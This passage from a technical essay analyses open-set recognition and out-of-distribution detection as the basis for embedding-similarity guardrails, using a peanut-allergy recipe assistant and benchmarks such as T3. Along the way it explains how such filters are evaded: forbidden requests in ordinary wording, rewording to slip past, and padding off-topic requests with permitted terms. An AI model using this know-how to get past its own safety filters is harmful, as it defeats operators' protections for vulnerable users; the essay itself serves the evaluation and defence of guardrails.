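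Ordinary learning theory doesn't cover classes that were absent from training. It bounds a classifier's error on new data by its training error plus a term that depends on the classifier's flexibility and the number of training examples. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) explains that this bound assumes a fixed source of data, and that new classes break this assumption.

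Scheirer and colleagues measured how far a task departs from the closed case by its openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, noticed that the openness formula can give a negative value. With 3 target classes (the ones the classifier has to recognise), 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, it gives −0.05. They replaced the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes, which gives 0.11. The choice of formula hardly matters for a public chatbot, because people send so many kinds of request that openness is close to 1 either way.

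Open space is everything further than some radius r from every known example of the class. Let O be the open space, S a large ball that contains both O and the examples, and f(x) a function that is 1 where the classifier applies the label and 0 elsewhere. Then

open space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

This is the share of the labelled region, by volume, that lies far from any example. A classifier can bring it to zero by labelling only the immediate surroundings of its examples, but it will then miss most new members of the class. Scheirer and colleagues therefore defined open-set recognition as minimising a sum,

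open space risk + λ × training error

where λ sets the weight of the training error. Their own classifier added a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that "dog" became a slab instead of half the space. As Geng and colleagues point out, a slab still extends without limit in the other directions.

### Scores that fall with distance

A 2014 paper by Scheirer and others, which Geng and colleagues summarise, solved that problem with the compact abating probability (CAP) model. "Abating" means that the score falls as an input moves away from the training data. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, restate the definition. A function A is abating if every input x has some training point x* for which

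0 < A(x) ≤ Ψ(|x − x*|)

where Ψ is a continuous function that decreases towards zero.

Suppose Ψ(d) = e^(−d) and the classifier applies the label wherever A(x) is at least 0.5. At any labelled point, e^(−d) must also be at least 0.5, so the point is within 0.69 of a training example. The labelled region is therefore bounded, because it lies inside a finite number of balls of radius 0.69. Raising the threshold to 0.9 shrinks the radius to 0.11. If r is 0.5, no labelled point is then in open space, so the open space risk is zero.

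The inequality gives an upper bound on the score but no lower bound. A(x) may be very small even right next to a training example, so the model limits where the label can be applied but doesn't guarantee that any new member of the class will receive it.

The model also does not specify how to choose the threshold. For one classifier built on it, the 2014 paper recommended a threshold of half the openness, but Geng and colleagues object that the openness is usually unknown.

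### Sums, averages and transformed spaces

Bendale and Boult (2014) extended the result to weighted sums of CAP models in *Towards Open World Recognition*. If a sum of n terms, with weights between 0 and 1, reaches a threshold τ, at least one term is at least τ/n. The ceiling on that term places the input within a fixed distance of a training example. The labelled region therefore again lies inside a finite number of balls, and a high enough threshold shrinks them all to radius r or less. Nothing in open space then gets the label, so the risk is exactly zero. The same holds for the maximum of several scores.

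The theorem covers similarity filters because cosine similarity between embeddings of length 1 falls as distance grows. It applies whether a filter scores by the highest similarity or the mean, once the scores are shifted to stay positive.

Bendale and Boult warn that a classifier at the zero-risk threshold may have "minimal or no generalization". With an averaged prototype, the only way to reach zero risk may be to block nothing. Suppose two stored peanut requests have a similarity of 0.20. Their average direction has a similarity of 0.77 to each, which is a distance of 0.67. If r is 0.5, the average itself lies in open space, and any threshold low enough to block something also blocks texts at the average.

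In their experiments, Bendale and Boult chose the threshold that best balanced errors on sample images from known and unknown categories, rather than the zero-risk threshold. With 500 known and 500 unknown categories, their method did almost 74% better than a nearest-average classifier that could not reject anything. This result is good evidence for rejecting distant images, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

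A second theorem states that if a classifier manages open space risk after a linear transformation, such as rescaling a feature or dropping some dimensions, it also manages that risk in the original space. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (Feng et al., 2024) cites this theorem as the theoretical foundation of its method. The only transformation the method uses is rescaling each feature, which is safe as long as no feature is scaled to zero.

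The theorem may guarantee nothing about a classifier that ignores some dimensions. For example, if a disc of radius 10 has one training example at its centre and r is 1, a classifier could use only the horizontal coordinate and label everything within 1 of the centre. Along that coordinate, every point it labels is within r of the example, but in the disc it labels a vertical strip that is 92% open space. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts a point on the line as open if any open point of the disc projects onto it. By that rule the whole line is open, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this classifier. Bendale and Boult note that a small risk in the reduced space may grow exponentially with the number of missing dimensions.

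### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applied the theory to neural networks. A typical image classifier ends with a step called softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so even a picture unlike anything in training has all its probability divided among the known classes. Rejecting pictures for which no class has a clearly highest probability helps only partly. *Learning and the Unknown*, a later review, explains that this is because a classifier can assign an unknown input a high probability for one class.

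OpenMax replaces softmax with a version that has an extra class for "unknown". For each known class, it averages the pre-softmax scores of correctly classified training images, then fits a statistical distribution to the largest distances between those images' scores and the average. For a new image, it uses these distributions to estimate how unusual the image's distance is from the average of each of the ten leading classes. It lowers a class's score more when the distance is more unusual, and adds the amount removed to "unknown". It rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is too low.

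The test of OpenMax used 50,000 images from known categories, 15,000 from unseen categories and 15,000 artificial images made to fool the network. OpenMax got 3,450 more images right than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without any rejection.

Under the accompanying theorem, a threshold on the "unknown" probability manages open space risk in the space of the network's scores, but the theorem does not cover distances between the images themselves. An image of a shark species missing from the training set can produce almost the same scores as an image of a known species, and Bendale and Boult say OpenMax will probably accept it. OpenMax also fails to detect a hammerhead image altered so that the network classifies it as a great white. Geng and colleagues cite later work in which OpenMax was as vulnerable as softmax to attacks aimed directly at the network's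 internal representations.

### The guarantee for a deny filter

In the peanut assistant's deny filter, the known class is "forbidden", the training examples are the two stored recipes, and applying the label means blocking. The theorem therefore limits what the filter can block. Lentil soup scored 0.24 against the nearer recipe, below the threshold of 0.47, so the filter cannot wrongly block it or any other request that far from both recipes.

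Groundnut stew (0.46) and satay sauce (0.38) also pass, which is consistent with the theory. A classifier that manages open space risk withholds its label from anything unlike its examples, and when that label is "forbidden", withholding it lets the request through. Lowering the threshold enough to catch both dishes would enlarge the blocked region and raise the open space risk, so reducing this risk in a deny filter works against coverage.

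The other term in the sum, training error, doesn't make up for this. Missing the satay adds to it only if the operator had already included satay in the labelled requests. A forbidden request that nobody thought of adds nothing to either term, so a deny filter can score perfectly on both and still let it through.

The theorem also does not help with the cookies made with sunflower-seed butter, which scored 0.66. It covers only false alarms far from the examples, and the cookies are closer to a stored recipe than the stew or the satay are.

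The operator decides what distance, r, counts as "far." The similarity threshold of 0.47 corresponds to a distance of 1.03 between embeddings. If r is 1.03, the filter has zero open space risk by definition. If r is 0.6, the peanut butter fudge (similarity 0.71, distance 0.76) lies in open space, and blocking it adds to the risk even though it is the correct decision.

### The guarantee for an allow filter

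Now suppose the operator instead stores two permitted requests, one for lentil soup and one for the sunflower-seed cookies, and passes any request that scores at least 0.50 against either. The known class is "permitted", and applying that label means answering the request. The scores are again invented, except that the score for peanut butter cookies has to be 0.66 because similarity is the same in both directions.

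| Request | Highest similarity to a permitted example | Filter's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato soup | 0.68 | Pass | Pass |
| How to sharpen a kitchen knife | 0.21 | Block | Pass |
| Satay sauce | 0.36 | Block | Block |
| Groundnut stew | 0.55 | Pass | Block |
| Peanut butter cookies | 0.66 | Pass | Block |

The theorem now limits which requests the filter accepts. The filter blocks satay even though the operator never thought of it, and it would block any other forbidden request equally far from the soup and the cookies. A deny filter lacks this protection against unfamiliar requests. However, the filter also blocks unfamiliar but harmless questions, such as the one from the cook with the blunt knife.

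The filter admits the stew and the peanut butter cookies because they resemble permitted requests. The theory guarantees only that everything the filter admits lies near a permitted example, and a forbidden request can lie near one too.

An operator can add a deny list without losing the guarantee, since a second test can only reduce what passes. If the operator stores the recipe for peanut butter cookies as a forbidden example with a threshold of 0.70, the combined filter blocks that recipe and still allows the sunflower-seed version. Groundnut stew passes both tests because it is close enough to lentil soup for the allow list and too far from peanut butter cookies for the deny list.

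### Different texts with the same embedding

All these guarantees concern distances between embeddings. The second of the 2014 theorems extends a bound from one set of vectors to another through a linear transformation, but an encoder is nonlinear and takes text as input. A small ball in embedding space can therefore contain the embeddings of any number of texts, and the theory does not require those texts to be alike.

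An encoder that accepts strings of 11,000 letters must give at least two of them exactly the same embedding if its embeddings consist of 1,536 numbers stored at 32 bits each. There are about 2^51,705 such strings, but at most 2^49,152 possible embeddings. Nearly all of the strings are gibberish, so the count doesn't prove that a readable peanut recipe shares an embedding with lentil soup. But no theorem about open space rules this out, and an allow filter with lentil soup as an example would pass such a recipe at every threshold.

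Two inputs that look different to people can be close together in feature space, and two that look the same can be far apart. Bendale and Boult show a picture of a hammerhead shark, altered in ways almost invisible to a person, that the network labelled as a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected it because its scores were far from those of typical scuba divers.

Even boundedness in embedding space is a weaker guarantee than it seems. In a supplement to the OpenMax paper, Bendale and Boult note that cosine distance lacks the compact abating property, because two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still be far apart in length. Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes this objection by placing all embeddings on a sphere. But every region of a sphere is bounded, including the whole sphere, so a filter that blocks everything also meets the condition. A cautious filter differs from a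 useless one only in the size of its blocked region relative to r.

### Is volume the right measure?

Scheirer and colleagues called their volume ratio "only one theoretical possibility", and Geng and colleagues describe it as qualitative. In many dimensions it is barely a ratio at all. Suppose a classifier has one training example and labels a ball whose radius is 1% larger than r. Its open space risk in d dimensions is

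1 − (1/1.01)^d

which is 2% in two dimensions and 99.99998% in 1,536. The measure then shows only whether the labelled radius exceeds r, a number that the operator chose. It also gives equal weight to regions where texts are common and regions where no text ever lands.

Jang and Kim object that the picture of balls around training examples suits only a few simple models. They instead define a labelled point as in open space if the network scores it clearly lower than every training example of the class. This definition is easier to apply to a neural network, but it no longer involves distance. A classifier with one flat boundary could label an unbounded region and still have zero risk, as long as the boundary sat close to its lowest-scoring training example. Jang and Kim rely on more flexible boundaries to avoid such regions.

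*Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a method that trains an encoder to keep known classes at least a fixed margin away from sample unknowns. The method does not bound open space directly, because that space is infinite, so its protection depends on how well the samples represent other unknowns.

*The Finer the Better* (2025) defines open space risk by probability rather than volume, as the expected rate at which a classifier labels inputs from unknown classes as known. This is the share of permitted requests that a deny filter blocks, or the share of forbidden requests that an allow filter admits. Operators care about both rates, but to calculate either, they need to know which unknown requests people will send and how often.

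*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) shows that a guarantee is possible with less knowledge. The operator needs a clean set of known examples, a sample of unlabelled traffic and an upper limit on the share of unknowns in that traffic. Suppose an allow filter blocks 2% of requests known to be permitted and 11% of ordinary traffic, and at most 10% of the traffic is forbidden. If the forbidden share is 10%, permitted requests make up 1.8 of the 11 percentage points blocked (0.9 × 2%). The other 9.2 points are forbidden requests, so the filter catches 92% of all forbidden requests. If the forbidden share is smaller, that percentage is higher. Leaving sampling error aside, the figure holds only for forbidden requests like those in the sample, so it soon stops applying to people who reword their requests to get past the filter.

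In *Beyond the Simplex*, Sharma and Mourya (2026) study a score that divides an input's distance to the nearest prototype by its average distance to the others. They prove that the accepted region lies inside a finite set of balls and that, if unknown inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the chance of accepting one falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. But real embeddings crowd together. In E5-large, random pairs of texts have an average similarity of 0.696, so most unrelated texts would pass a threshold of 0.47. One version of the bound has an extra term for uneven spread, but with E5-large that term would be so large that the bound would be almost uninformative. In the paper's tests on images, the distance ratio usually did worse than simpler scores, such as the distance to nearby training examples.

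*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) estimates how reliable decisions are without changing the encoder, the stored examples or the acceptance rule. That would suit an operator who can't retrain anything. But the usual text benchmarks in this field are collections such as AG News and DBpedia, with some of the topics treated as unknown. Telling sport from business is much easier than telling peanut butter cookies from the sunflower-seed version.

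## Does it work to bound what is allowed and reject the rest?

Open-set theory guarantees that an allow filter blocks requests far from its permitted examples, but not that forbidden requests are far from them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a branch of machine learning, tests this separation on data. A detector learns from examples of one source, the in-distribution data, and then decides whether each new input comes from a different source. In a guardrail, the in-distribution data are permitted requests, and designers hope the detector will recognize forbidden ones as different.

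### Density models that prefer foreign images

One approach is to fit a model that assigns each input a probability density, a measure of how tightly the training data cluster around that point, and to reject inputs with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tried this with several kinds of image model in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained one model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers.

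They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the density of a typical house number was about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A filter that rejected low-density images would have rejected the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

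The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of model. Averaging five separately trained models didn't help. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that the two sets of photographs have nearly the same average pixel values, but that the house numbers vary less around that average. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose a model has learned a standard bell curve in each of d independent coordinates. For data with mean 0 and variance v in each coordinate, the average log density is

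−(d/2)(log 2π + v)

The training data have v = 1, so foreign data with v = 0.8 score higher by 0.1d, or about 307 for 3,072 coordinates. Density is highest at the centre of the bell curve, but hardly any training points are there, because in so many dimensions nearly all of them lie about √d from the centre. Reducing the images' variance by greying them raised their density, as this explanation predicts.

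Researchers later proposed a typicality test, which accepts an input only if its log density is close to the average for the training data. That test would reject the foreign data in the bell-curve example for scoring too high, but it would accept any foreign input whose log density was near that average.

### Would a perfect density model be enough?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even if the model had learned the density perfectly, because density depends on how one records the data. If f is a smooth, reversible change of units, the density of the converted value is

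p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks nine times as unusual as 0.9. If someone records x⁴ instead, which contains the same information, the densities of the same two observations become 0.62 and 50, and 0.9 looks 81 times as unusual as 0.1.

Under weak assumptions, a reversible change in how data are recorded can spread any distribution evenly over a cube. Every point then has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single any out. Another such change can produce any density ranking of the points. Le Lan and Dinh hold that, given unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how it was recorded.

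If one rejects that principle and holds that some ways of recording data are better than others, then choosing a representation already involves a judgement about what counts as unusual. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making such judgements explicit. In an allow filter, choosing the encoder involves that judgement.

What a density model leaves out is easiest to see from Bayes' rule, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use to make a similar point. The odds that an input x is foreign are

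P(foreign | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)] × [P(foreign) / P(familiar)]

Changing units multiplies the densities of familiar and foreign data by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, but a model of the familiar data supplies only the first density. In one of the paper's examples, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2. The values −2 and 2 are equally dense among familiar data, yet the odds of being foreign are about 3,000 times higher at 2. A guardrail would therefore also need the density of forbidden requests, which the operator of an allow filter hoped not to need.

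Results from learning theory are mixed on whether the task is possible. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) derived a condition that any learnable case must meet and proved that learning is impossible in several settings. Learning is difficult when permitted and forbidden requests share a region of embedding space, because the best decision there depends on how common each kind is, which can't be estimated from permitted examples. Fang adds that the conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and identifies practical cases in which learning is possible.

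Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive if uniform learnability is relaxed to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough whatever the data are, while non-uniform learnability lets that number depend on the case. The weaker version would be less reassuring to an operator, who might know that some number of permitted requests is enough without knowing whether it is 500 or 500,000.

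### Unusual features and new meanings

Most current detectors work with a network's internal features instead of raw pixels, much as a similarity filter works with embeddings. Li and colleagues object that such a detector tests for unusual features, not for whether an input belongs to a new category. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard distance score would flag dogs as outside those categories. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

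Li and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from the features themselves. For each of several networks, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign images, an advantage no real detector has. On a difficult set of foreign images, this classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect, even with the largest network. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better on the same features.

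A larger part of the error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the directions that best separated familiar from foreign images, the distance score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them required knowing which foreign images to expect.

This criticism applies most directly to networks trained to sort the permitted inputs into classes. A guardrail's encoder has learned from much more varied text and can surely distinguish cats from dogs, but it may not separate peanut brittle from almond brittle sharply enough for an allergy policy.

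Researchers distinguish far cases, which have little in common with the training data, from near cases, which resemble it. Detectors have become good at far cases, but near ones remain difficult. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 18 detectors on networks trained to recognise the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With one widely used network, the detector MDS++ had an AUROC of 0.933 on far images and 0.799 on near ones. An approach that uses a model of both images and text shows a similar gap. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 0.967 on pictures of textures, a far case, and 0.802 and 0.842 on two near sets.

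According to Shin and Kim, a far image mostly does not activate the features typical of the class the network assigns it to, while a near image activates them much as a true member would. They find the 16 features most active in each class and measure whether an image's combination of them is unusual for that class. Adding this measure to MDS++ raised the near score to 0.811 and lowered the far score to 0.923. The measure improved near detection for all 18 detectors on all seven networks they tried, but usually by only a few points.

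An allow filter can more easily reject off-topic requests, which are far from what it permits, than forbidden requests on a permitted subject, which are close to it. Deny filters have the reverse problem with safety-adjacent terms, which are acceptable but close to what the filter forbids.

### *Trust the Typical*

The most ambitious attempt to build a text guardrail this way is T3, from *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026). It was trained on about 40,000 safe examples, and no harmful ones, from public collections of instructions and conversations. The main text names three collections, but the appendix adds a fourth, hh-rlhf, whose supposedly safe answers, the paper notes, contain lists of profanities.

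T3 embeds each text with three encoders. For each encoder, it uses neighbourhoods to compare the new text with the safe ones. A safe text's neighbourhood is a ball that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the safe texts, and a new text's neighbourhood extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the texts under test. T3 then calculates four statistics.

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
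| Precision | Whether the new text lies in any safe text's neighbourhood |
| Density | How many safe texts' neighbourhoods contain it, scaled by k and the number of safe texts |
| Recall | The share of safe texts that lie in the new text's neighbourhood |
| Coverage | Whether any safe text lies in the new text's neighbourhood |

With three encoders, each text gets twelve numbers. T3 then fits a one-class model to the numbers for safe texts and flags any new text whose numbers are unusual. The model is either a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe examples, or a Gaussian mixture, which represents them as a set of bell-shaped clusters.

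Ganguly and colleagues prove several facts about these statistics. If n new texts come from the same source as the safe ones, the chance that a given safe text lies in a given new text's neighbourhood is k/n. The reason is that the safe text's distance from the new text is equally likely to hold any rank among n distances, and it has to be one of the k smallest. They also prove that average coverage falls whenever the two sources differ. With equally large samples, the chance that a new text is covered approaches

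1 − e^(−kr)

where r is the density of safe texts at that point divided by the density of new ones.

These results concern averages over many texts, and a difference can be clear in an average but almost invisible in a single text. For k = 5, the chance is 99.3% where the two sources are equally dense, and still 91.8% where harmful texts are twice as dense as safe ones. Coverage alone could show that a large batch contained something odd, but it would rarely identify the harmful text. T3 relies on combining twelve numbers, and only experiments can show how well that works for individual texts.

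### Where T3 succeeds and fails

The table gives AUROC on six of the paper's benchmarks. For comparison, it includes the trained classifier DuoGuard and a plain nearest-neighbour score, which is the method closest to an ordinary allow filter.

| Benchmark | T3, support vector machine | T3, Gaussian mixture | DuoGuard | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.827 | 0.803 |
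| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.824 | 0.425 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.801 | 0.560 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.379 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.728 | 0.853 | 0.221 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.842 | 0.450 |

T3 is close to perfect on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, but does much worse than DuoGuard on BeaverTails and XSTest, whose harmful prompts are mostly ordinary questions.

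The older methods did worse. Most had an FPR@95 above 90%, and on several benchmarks their AUROC was far below 0.5. The nearest-neighbour method's AUROC of 0.221 on BeaverTails means it rated a random harmful prompt as more familiar than a random safe one 78% of the time. This resembles the house-numbers case. A large set of safe instructions contains many long, unusual texts, and a short, plain, harmful question may well be closer to the rest of the set than those texts are. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

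T3's headline result is an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, against 75.2% for DuoGuard. Ganguly and colleagues give the usual definition of this measure, a rate of false alarms, but their figures fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful prompts that pass when the filter accepts 95% of safe ones. On OR-Bench, they report a rate of 22.17% for one version of T3, which matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts tested but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. Both T3 rates on MaliciousInstruct are whole percentages, which also fits the reverse definition because that dataset has 100 harmful prompts.

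If they calculated every rate this way, T3 missed 2.0% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe prompts. That is still an excellent result on this benchmark, but at that rate a service with 100,000 permitted requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them. AUROC is unaffected because it doesn't depend on which class is counted as positive.

Perspective, a commercial moderation service, was a stronger competitor than DuoGuard. Its rate on OffensEval was 51.7%. On Civil Comments, a set of toxic web comments, it did better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

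Another doubt is that recall and coverage depend on the other texts being tested. Using only precision and density, T3 had rates of 21% to 35% on four benchmarks. With all four statistics, the rates were between 0.1% and 1.6%. In a benchmark, a harmful prompt is tested alongside many others like it, so its neighbourhood is small and probably contains no safe text. In live traffic, forbidden requests may be rare. The nearest neighbours of a forbidden request would then be mostly permitted requests further away, making its neighbourhood larger and more likely to include safe texts. T3's rates on a real service would therefore probably be closer to 21–35% than the headline figures suggest.

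### Harm or dataset style?

In most of these tests, the harmful texts came from one dataset and the safe texts from others. Offensive tweets also differ from polite instructions in length, spelling, punctuation and subject, so a detector that only recognised tweets could score almost as well on OffensEval. T3 also had AUROCs above 0.99 on policy violations involving computer code and human resources, but the safe texts were general-purpose instructions. A filter that rejected all writing about human resources would get the same result.

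It is an inference that differences in style explain much of T3's success. To settle the question for OffensEval, researchers could run T3 on inoffensive tweets from the same collection and count how many it flags.

T3 did best on tweets and worst on ordinary questions, which supports the inference. The team's handling of WildGuardMix also supports it. That collection labels prompts both for harm and for whether they imitate an attack, and the team counted a prompt as harmful if it had either label. Flagging a harmless prompt written in the style of an attack therefore counted as a success.

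Style can't easily explain everything, though. On OR-Bench, the safe and toxic prompts come from the same project, and T3 still had an AUROC of 0.911 or 0.934, depending on the version. It had also been trained on 3,500 of the project's safe prompts, included because they tend to make chatbots refuse unnecessarily. The safe and toxic prompts may still differ in style, since they come from separate parts of the collection, but less than tweets and instructions do. Llama Guard, a trained classifier, missed fewer prompts there (14.8%, against 22.2% and 25.2% for the two versions of T3).

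The closest direct test of such an effect uses images. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) examined detectors that developers adjust using some foreign images. The usual test uses other images from the same foreign dataset. Lee and Kang also tested the detectors on a foreign dataset they had never seen.

| Familiar images | Detector | Same foreign dataset | New foreign dataset |
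|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Not fitted to foreign images | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet | Linear detector fitted to foreign images | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | Not fitted to foreign images | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear detector fitted to foreign images | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the improvement disappeared with a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the one that had seen no foreign images. It had learned to recognise particular datasets instead of novelty in general. Simpler adjustments lost less, and choosing a single constant on a designated validation dataset lost nothing.

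T3 avoids this problem because it never trains on harmful text. But Lee and Kang show that a detector can easily tell datasets apart, and any detector that does so scores better on T3's tests, however it was trained.

### Similarity to the average safe answer

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) removed much of this confusion by comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. It tested the simplest allow filter, which averages the embeddings of known safe answers and scores a new answer by its cosine similarity to that average. Zanbaghi and colleagues proposed this score in 2025 for detecting sleeper agents, models that misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears.

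People labeled two of the datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and Kadadekar kept only the prompts in them that had both a safe and an unsafe answer. The third, Aegis, is weaker evidence because a jury of language models labeled it and its safe and unsafe answers weren't matched by prompt. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four frozen encoders, except in the two surface-feature rows, which have single values because they don't involve an encoder.

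| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the answer | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve surface features, such as length and punctuation | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

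On the human-labelled data, similarity to the safe average was about as good as guessing, and twelve surface features that ignore meaning beat it every time. On Aegis, unsafe answers clearly tended to be closer to the safe average than safe ones were. The embeddings did contain useful information, because ranking answers along the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one beat chance in all twelve combinations of dataset and encoder.

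A score computed from the prompt alone predicted whether the answer was safe with an AUROC of 0.679 to 0.731 on the complete BeaverTails data, but only 0.522 to 0.548 on the prompt-matched data. A filter tested on the complete data could therefore seem to detect unsafe answers when it was partly detecting the prompts that tend to produce them.

### Why safe examples don't reveal the direction of harm

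Kadadekar also gives a short proof that safe examples alone can't establish whether the score points the right way. Let μ_s be the average of the safe embeddings, each of length 1, and let a be the length of μ_s. Assume a is strictly between 0 and 1, which is normal when the answers vary. The prototype is the unit vector e = μ_s/a, and the score of an answer z is z · e. The average score of safe answers is

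μ_s · e = a

If every unsafe answer lies at either e or its opposite, −e, and a share (1 + b)/2 lies at e, the average unsafe score is b. The safe data don't restrict b, so it can be higher or lower than a.

For example, let a = 0.7. Suppose 75% of unsafe answers lie at e and 25% at −e. They then average 0.5, and safe answers score higher. If instead 95% lie at e and 5% at −e, unsafe answers average 0.9 and score higher than safe ones. The safe answers are identical in both cases, so the operator can't use them to determine which case is real, however many there are.

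This can happen because the average of a group need not be near its members. Safe answers on many subjects point in many directions, so they are only moderately similar to their average. Unsafe answers can be closer to that average than the safe ones.

With an unsafe average μ_u as well, the operator can use the score z · (μ_s − μ_u). The difference between the average safe and unsafe scores is then

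(μ_s − μ_u) · (μ_s − μ_u) = |μ_s − μ_u|²

which is never negative. The direction is right on average, although individual answers may still be on the wrong side. The matched pairs in CALM use the same idea on a smaller scale.

The unsafe examples don't necessarily need labels. Suppose the operator has a sample of ordinary traffic in which a share π_u of answers is unsafe, and its average is μ_m. If the safe and unsafe answers in it are like those elsewhere,

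μ_s − μ_m = π_u(μ_s − μ_u)

The direction is the same, but with 5% unsafe answers the signal is a twentieth as strong, and random differences between samples can hide it. In Kadadekar's tests on the human-labelled data, unlabelled samples with 5% unsafe answers gave AUROCs of 0.481 to 0.533. The same number of unsafe answers with labels (105 for one dataset and 634 for the other) gave 0.571 to 0.693.

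Reference examples also have to resemble the inputs that the system will later receive. Li and colleagues trained an image network on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like the first two classes than cups or skyscrapers are.

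Even the better direction rejected most safe answers. Kadadekar set thresholds meant to let through 5% of unsafe answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter with an unsafe average accepted 15% to 26% of safe answers, compared with 4% to 6% for the safe average alone. On BeaverTails, both filters accepted less than 10% of safe answers. Kadadekar recommends using these scores for diagnosis, not as filters.

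The study concerns a single averaged prototype scored by cosine similarity. Kadadekar says it doesn't rule out other one-class methods, such as those that estimate the density or the boundary of the safe data. T3 is one of these, and an allow filter that stores many examples and uses the highest similarity is a cruder one. The proof covers neither, but both can still fail for the more general reason that you can't tell from safe data where unsafe data lie.

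### Ordinary requests and narrow applications

A harmful request can have ordinary wording. "Could you give me a recipe for peanut butter cookies?" is a very typical recipe request, and it is forbidden because of who is asking. A filter trained on thousands of recipe requests would probably rate it as more typical than a polite question about substituting sunflower-seed butter.

Ganguly and colleagues assume that attacks on a model must depart from the patterns of natural language. This is plausible for gibberish strings optimised by computer to break a model, but much less so for a plain request for something forbidden. However, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 against one attack that uses ordinary language, disguising harmful requests as questions from a student. The test used only 46 prompts, all produced by that method, so T3 may have detected their shared disguise rather than the harmful requests.

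Ganguly and colleagues also tested the hh-rlhf data, treating the answers that people preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did noticeably better than chance, and the similarity between the two kinds of answer was above 0.95. People may reject an answer merely because it is less helpful, so this test doesn't isolate harm. They nonetheless conclude that the approach works when safe and harmful content occupy separate regions and fails when they overlap. They suggest combining T3 with a system that can reason about intent in borderline cases.

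An operator can sometimes avoid the overlap by changing the policy. A company that runs a maths tutor may not need to recognise harm if it can refuse everything except maths. Most forbidden requests are then far from anything permitted, and refusing a harmless question about cooking is no longer a mistake. Ganguly and colleagues used maths problems as the permitted data and subjects such as philosophy, literature and cooking as the foreign data. Nearly every method did extremely well, including older ones that had failed on harmful prompts.

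This works only to the extent that the permitted subject contains nothing forbidden. If the maths tutor must not answer questions from an exam in progress, the filter will let those questions through because they are typical maths problems. People can also move an off-topic request closer to the permitted subject, as Rzepka and colleagues did by adding export-control terms.

The recipe assistant's scope is harder to narrow, because peanut dishes are scattered among the permitted ones. Its operator could limit it to soups, which would exclude the cookies and the brittle. But groundnut stew is similar to the permitted soups, so it would probably still get through.

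## Can a region of embedding space be certified?

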